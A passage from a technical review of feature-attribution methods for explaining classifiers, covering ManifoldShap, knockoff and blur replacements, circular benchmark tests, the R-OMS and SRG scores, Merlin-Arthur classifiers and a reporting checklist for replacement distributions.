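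Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, so changing the model only outside Z cannot affect v(S). Among all distributions with such a guarantee, theirs is as close as possible to the unconditional one.

In their main synthetic experiment, two features have a correlation of 0.85 and the correct output equals the first feature. They altered the model by adding five times the second feature to its output, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. They explained 500 points and counted how often the second feature ranked first. For the unaltered model, the second feature ranked first for none of the points with unconditional values, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional values. For the altered model, it ranked first for more than half of the points with unconditional values and about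 10% with ManifoldShap.

Taufiq and colleagues measured the size of the errors in a separate experiment with a correlation of 0.90 and a yes-or-no model, rescaling the values so that their absolute sizes added up to 1. After they altered the model, ManifoldShap's errors centred on zero and mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Unconditional values had the largest errors, and the errors of conditional values were consistently centred away from zero. An error of 0.2 is a fifth of the total credit, so ManifoldShap is better suited to finding the dominant feature than to ranking minor ones.

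Taufiq and colleagues also tested Slack's attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race for realistic inputs and two invented columns for all others. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. Unconditional values ranked an invented column first more often than race, as the attack was designed to achieve. Conditional values did too, because the invented columns correlated with race. But the experiment used the same detector to switch the classifier's behaviour and to choose which completions ManifoldShap discarded. An auditor would have to build a detector without knowing the developer's, and the protection would be weaker wherever the two detectors gave different results.

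The result also depends on which feature combinations Z includes. In the original ship dataset, ships without water and water without ships each make up 1% of the photographs. If Z includes these combinations, the water classifier's Shapley values are 0 for the ship and 0.5 for the water. If Z excludes them, both values are 0.25, so the ship gets half of the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it. Taufiq and colleagues observed the same effect at a correlation of 0.99, where ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional completion. ManifoldShap therefore helps least when features are almost perfectly correlated, which is when unconditional and conditional explanations differ most.

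### Knockoffs and blur

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, worry that inpainted values resemble the originals so closely that relevant pixels go unnoticed. They replace removed pixels with knockoffs, artificial copies of features that statisticians use to select variables. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must add no information about the outcome. Within these limits, they should be as uncorrelated with the originals as possible.

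The swapping condition keeps completions realistic, but it also preserves the correlations between kept and removed features. Swapping only the water feature must leave the relation between ship and water unchanged, so in 98% of photographs with a ship, the knockoff for water equals 1. Ideal knockoffs would hide this cue as reliably as conditional completion does.

Popescu and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a variational autoencoder. They set one pixel to zero, encoded and decoded the image, took the decoded value as that pixel's knockoff, and moved on to the next pixel. Because this is slow, they made one knockoff image per digit and reused it. The knockoff image usually looked like a typical digit of the same class or a complementary one.

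The replacements were compared by swapping random pixels, then measuring how similar the image remained to the original and what probability the classifier still gave the correct class. The goal was low similarity with high probability. Knockoffs from an autoencoder that compressed each digit to 5 numbers did best, ahead of inpainting and setting pixels to black. With 16 numbers, the autoencoder overfitted and the trade-off was poor. However, a replacement can also meet this goal by restoring the evidence for the class. The knockoff image is also computed from the whole digit, including the pixels that are later removed, so those pixels still influence the completion.

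Blurring has a similar weakness, since it spreads the removed pixels out instead of discarding them. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every L pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). With σ = 30, stripes 50 pixels apart lose more than 99.9% of their contrast, but stripes 200 pixels apart keep 64%. The sea around a ship would lose its waves but stay blue. Blurring can therefore show whether a model needs fine detail, but not whether it needs a region at all.

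### Why a method should not be tested with its own noise

Tests that remove features in order of relevance also need replacement values, and drawing them from the same distribution as the explanation makes the test circular. If RDE finds the set of k features that gives the lowest expected distortion under V when kept, no other set of k features can score better in a test that measures expected distortion with V. A good score, as in the original RDE experiments, shows that the search worked, but it is not evidence that V was a good choice.

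A test with conditional completions can give a wrong explanation a high score. If ships and water always appear together, "the ship" would get a perfect score as an explanation of a classifier that detects water.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much an explanation gains when the test uses the same replacement. They computed Shapley values for image patches with four kinds of replacement and tested each set of values with all four. With two negligible exceptions, the explanation that used the test's own replacement scored highest. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and those that used the average colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best method that does not rely on replacement, scored 0.35. Matching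 therefore gave a clear advantage, but Shapley values outscored LRP even when they used the average colour.

### Scoring the completions themselves

Blücher and colleagues also propose a way to compare replacements before computing any explanations. They remove random patches from an image, fill the gaps, and record the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the original image. They call this the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. A high score indicates that the model can still use the remaining evidence.

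Five replacements were scored: the average colour, patches from a random training image, a constant colour sampled from the image itself, a simple fill from neighbouring pixels, and inpainting with a diffusion model. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Patches from a random training image were realistic on their own but scored low because they did not match the rest of the image. The choice of replacement affected the score more than the number or shape of the patches being replaced.

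The score also depends on the model. A standard ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly when patches were filled with the average colour, while another ResNet-50, trained with heavily altered images, had learned to ignore such patches. An analyst should therefore measure the score for the model being explained rather than judge completions by eye alone.

R-OMS can be high even when the completions restore removed cues. For the water classifier and a photograph with a ship and water, the average score over removing zero, one and two features is 0.75 with uniform draws and 0.83 with conditional draws. The conditional score is higher because the completions put the water back. R-OMS is useful for detecting noise that disturbs the model, but the analyst still has to inspect the completions for restored cues.

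The same paper also addresses the problem that removal tests often rank methods differently depending on whether the most or least relevant patches are removed first. A good explanation makes the score fall quickly when the most relevant go first and keeps it high when the least relevant go first. The rankings differ partly because the two orders leave different amounts of room for improvement. If random removal gives an average score of 0.8, removing the most relevant patches first can lower it by up to 0.8, but removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 0.2.

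Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one average from the other:

SRG = (average score, least relevant first) − (average score, most relevant first).

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is zero for a random ranking, and its maximum does not depend on the random baseline. One study ranked five explanation methods and a random one on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 combinations of replacement, patch count and model. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings and removing the least relevant first produced 23, while SRG produced only 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.011 and 0.013 with the two removal orders and 0.0005 with SRG.

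SRG makes it harder to pick a test that favours a particular method, but tests that agree can still be wrong. None of the 40 combinations used uniform noise. Haufe and colleagues also object that removal tests cannot detect the problem suppressor variables cause. Removing age from the disease model makes its predictions worse, so a removal test gives a higher score to an explanation that highlights age, even if the researcher wanted to know what is related to the disease.

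### Training a classifier that needs no reference distribution

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the data distribution by training a new kind of classifier, named after the Merlin-Arthur protocol from complexity theory. It consists of three algorithms. Arthur is a classifier that receives part of an input and either names a class or answers "don't know". Merlin chooses a part meant to lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana chooses one meant to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur's input does not indicate which of them chose the part.

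Morgana's role is to prevent secret codes between Merlin and Arthur. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of boats and islands, all showing both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever the photograph contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would learn to classify perfectly from parts that reveal nothing about the class. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" when he sees only sea or sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island.

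Two error rates measure how well this works. Completeness is at least 1 − ε_c if Arthur, given Merlin's choices, classifies at least that share of each class correctly. Soundness is at least 1 − ε_s if Morgana fools Arthur on at most a share ε_s of each class. Anyone can estimate both on test data. The quantity of interest is precision: of all inputs that contain the part Merlin chose, how many belong to the same class as the original? Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

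1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α is how often Morgana succeeds compared with Merlin when a suitable part exists. The constant κ, called asymmetric feature correlation, measures how differently features cluster in the two classes. If both error rates are 5% and all three constants are 1, the average precision is at least 90%. For two equally common classes, Merlin's choice then provides at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class. If κ is 10 instead, these lower bounds fall to about 60% and 0.03 bits.

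A small dataset shows why κ matters. One class has six photographs, each of a different fruit, and one photograph of six different fish. The other class has six photographs, each of one of those fish, and one photograph of all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This strategy fails only on the two photographs with six items, so both error rates are 1/7. But every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so the true precision is 50%. With κ = 6, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 36%. Nobody knows how to compute κ for realistic datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small and suspect that a large κ would be hard for Merlin to exploit.

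They tested the bound on pairs of MNIST digits, where small parts occur in enough images to estimate the precision. One part that Merlin chose from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. The measured precision was always above the bound calculated under this assumption. The bound was close for larger parts but very loose for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. In a test with five digits and no Morgana, accuracy stayed high even when the parts revealed little about the digit, as with the sea and the sky. With Morgana, errors increased instead.

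Another test used census data and a classifier trained to select only men. Merlin could show one feature and received a penalty for showing sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin signalled sex through education and working hours. When soundness had to be at least 90%, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin could no longer help Arthur discriminate. By contrast, networks trained to mislead six standard explanation methods predicted sex with more than 98% accuracy while the explanations barely highlighted it.

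The guarantee applies only to a classifier trained in this way, so the method cannot explain a model that is already trained. The theory covers two classes, and the experiments use small datasets. An informative part of the input can also be a spurious cue. If almost every boat in the dataset is on water, Merlin may show Arthur the water. But Arthur then decides from the water alone, so the explanation shows what the decision was based on.

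### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, covering the model and the score explained, the features and how they are grouped, the reference distribution, the value function, the sampling method, the mathematical properties that hold, the number of samples and random seeds, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. One suggested sanity check is to replace the model's weights with random ones, because an explanation that hardly changes when this is done cannot be describing what the model learned.

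One of their examples shows how easily a source of error goes unreported. They explain a credit model's predicted probability of default using 1,000 reference records and an exact algorithm, and state that there is no sampling error. The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average prediction at about 0.04 with 95% confidence.

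None of the ten items asks for a second distribution. A report on an explanation made by replacing features should therefore add this to the checklist and give enough detail for someone else to repeat both runs:

- **Distribution:** its type and parameters, the range and scale on which it was applied, whether features were drawn separately, and whether the draws depended on the kept features.
- **Data:** the records used to fit or sample it, or the training data of the generator, with several completions for readers to inspect.
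- **Sampling:** the number of draws per kept set, the random seeds, and how much the result varied between runs.
- **Sensitivity:** the second distribution, the features that became relevant or irrelevant under it, any values that changed sign, and the results of the follow-up tests.

A report on an image classifier should describe the distribution precisely enough for others to repeat the sampling, for example as "independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 for each colour value, before normalisation, with 740 draws per kept set" rather than "random noise". If a region is relevant under this distribution but irrelevant under inpainting, the report should include both explanations and whether the inpainting restored the missing content.
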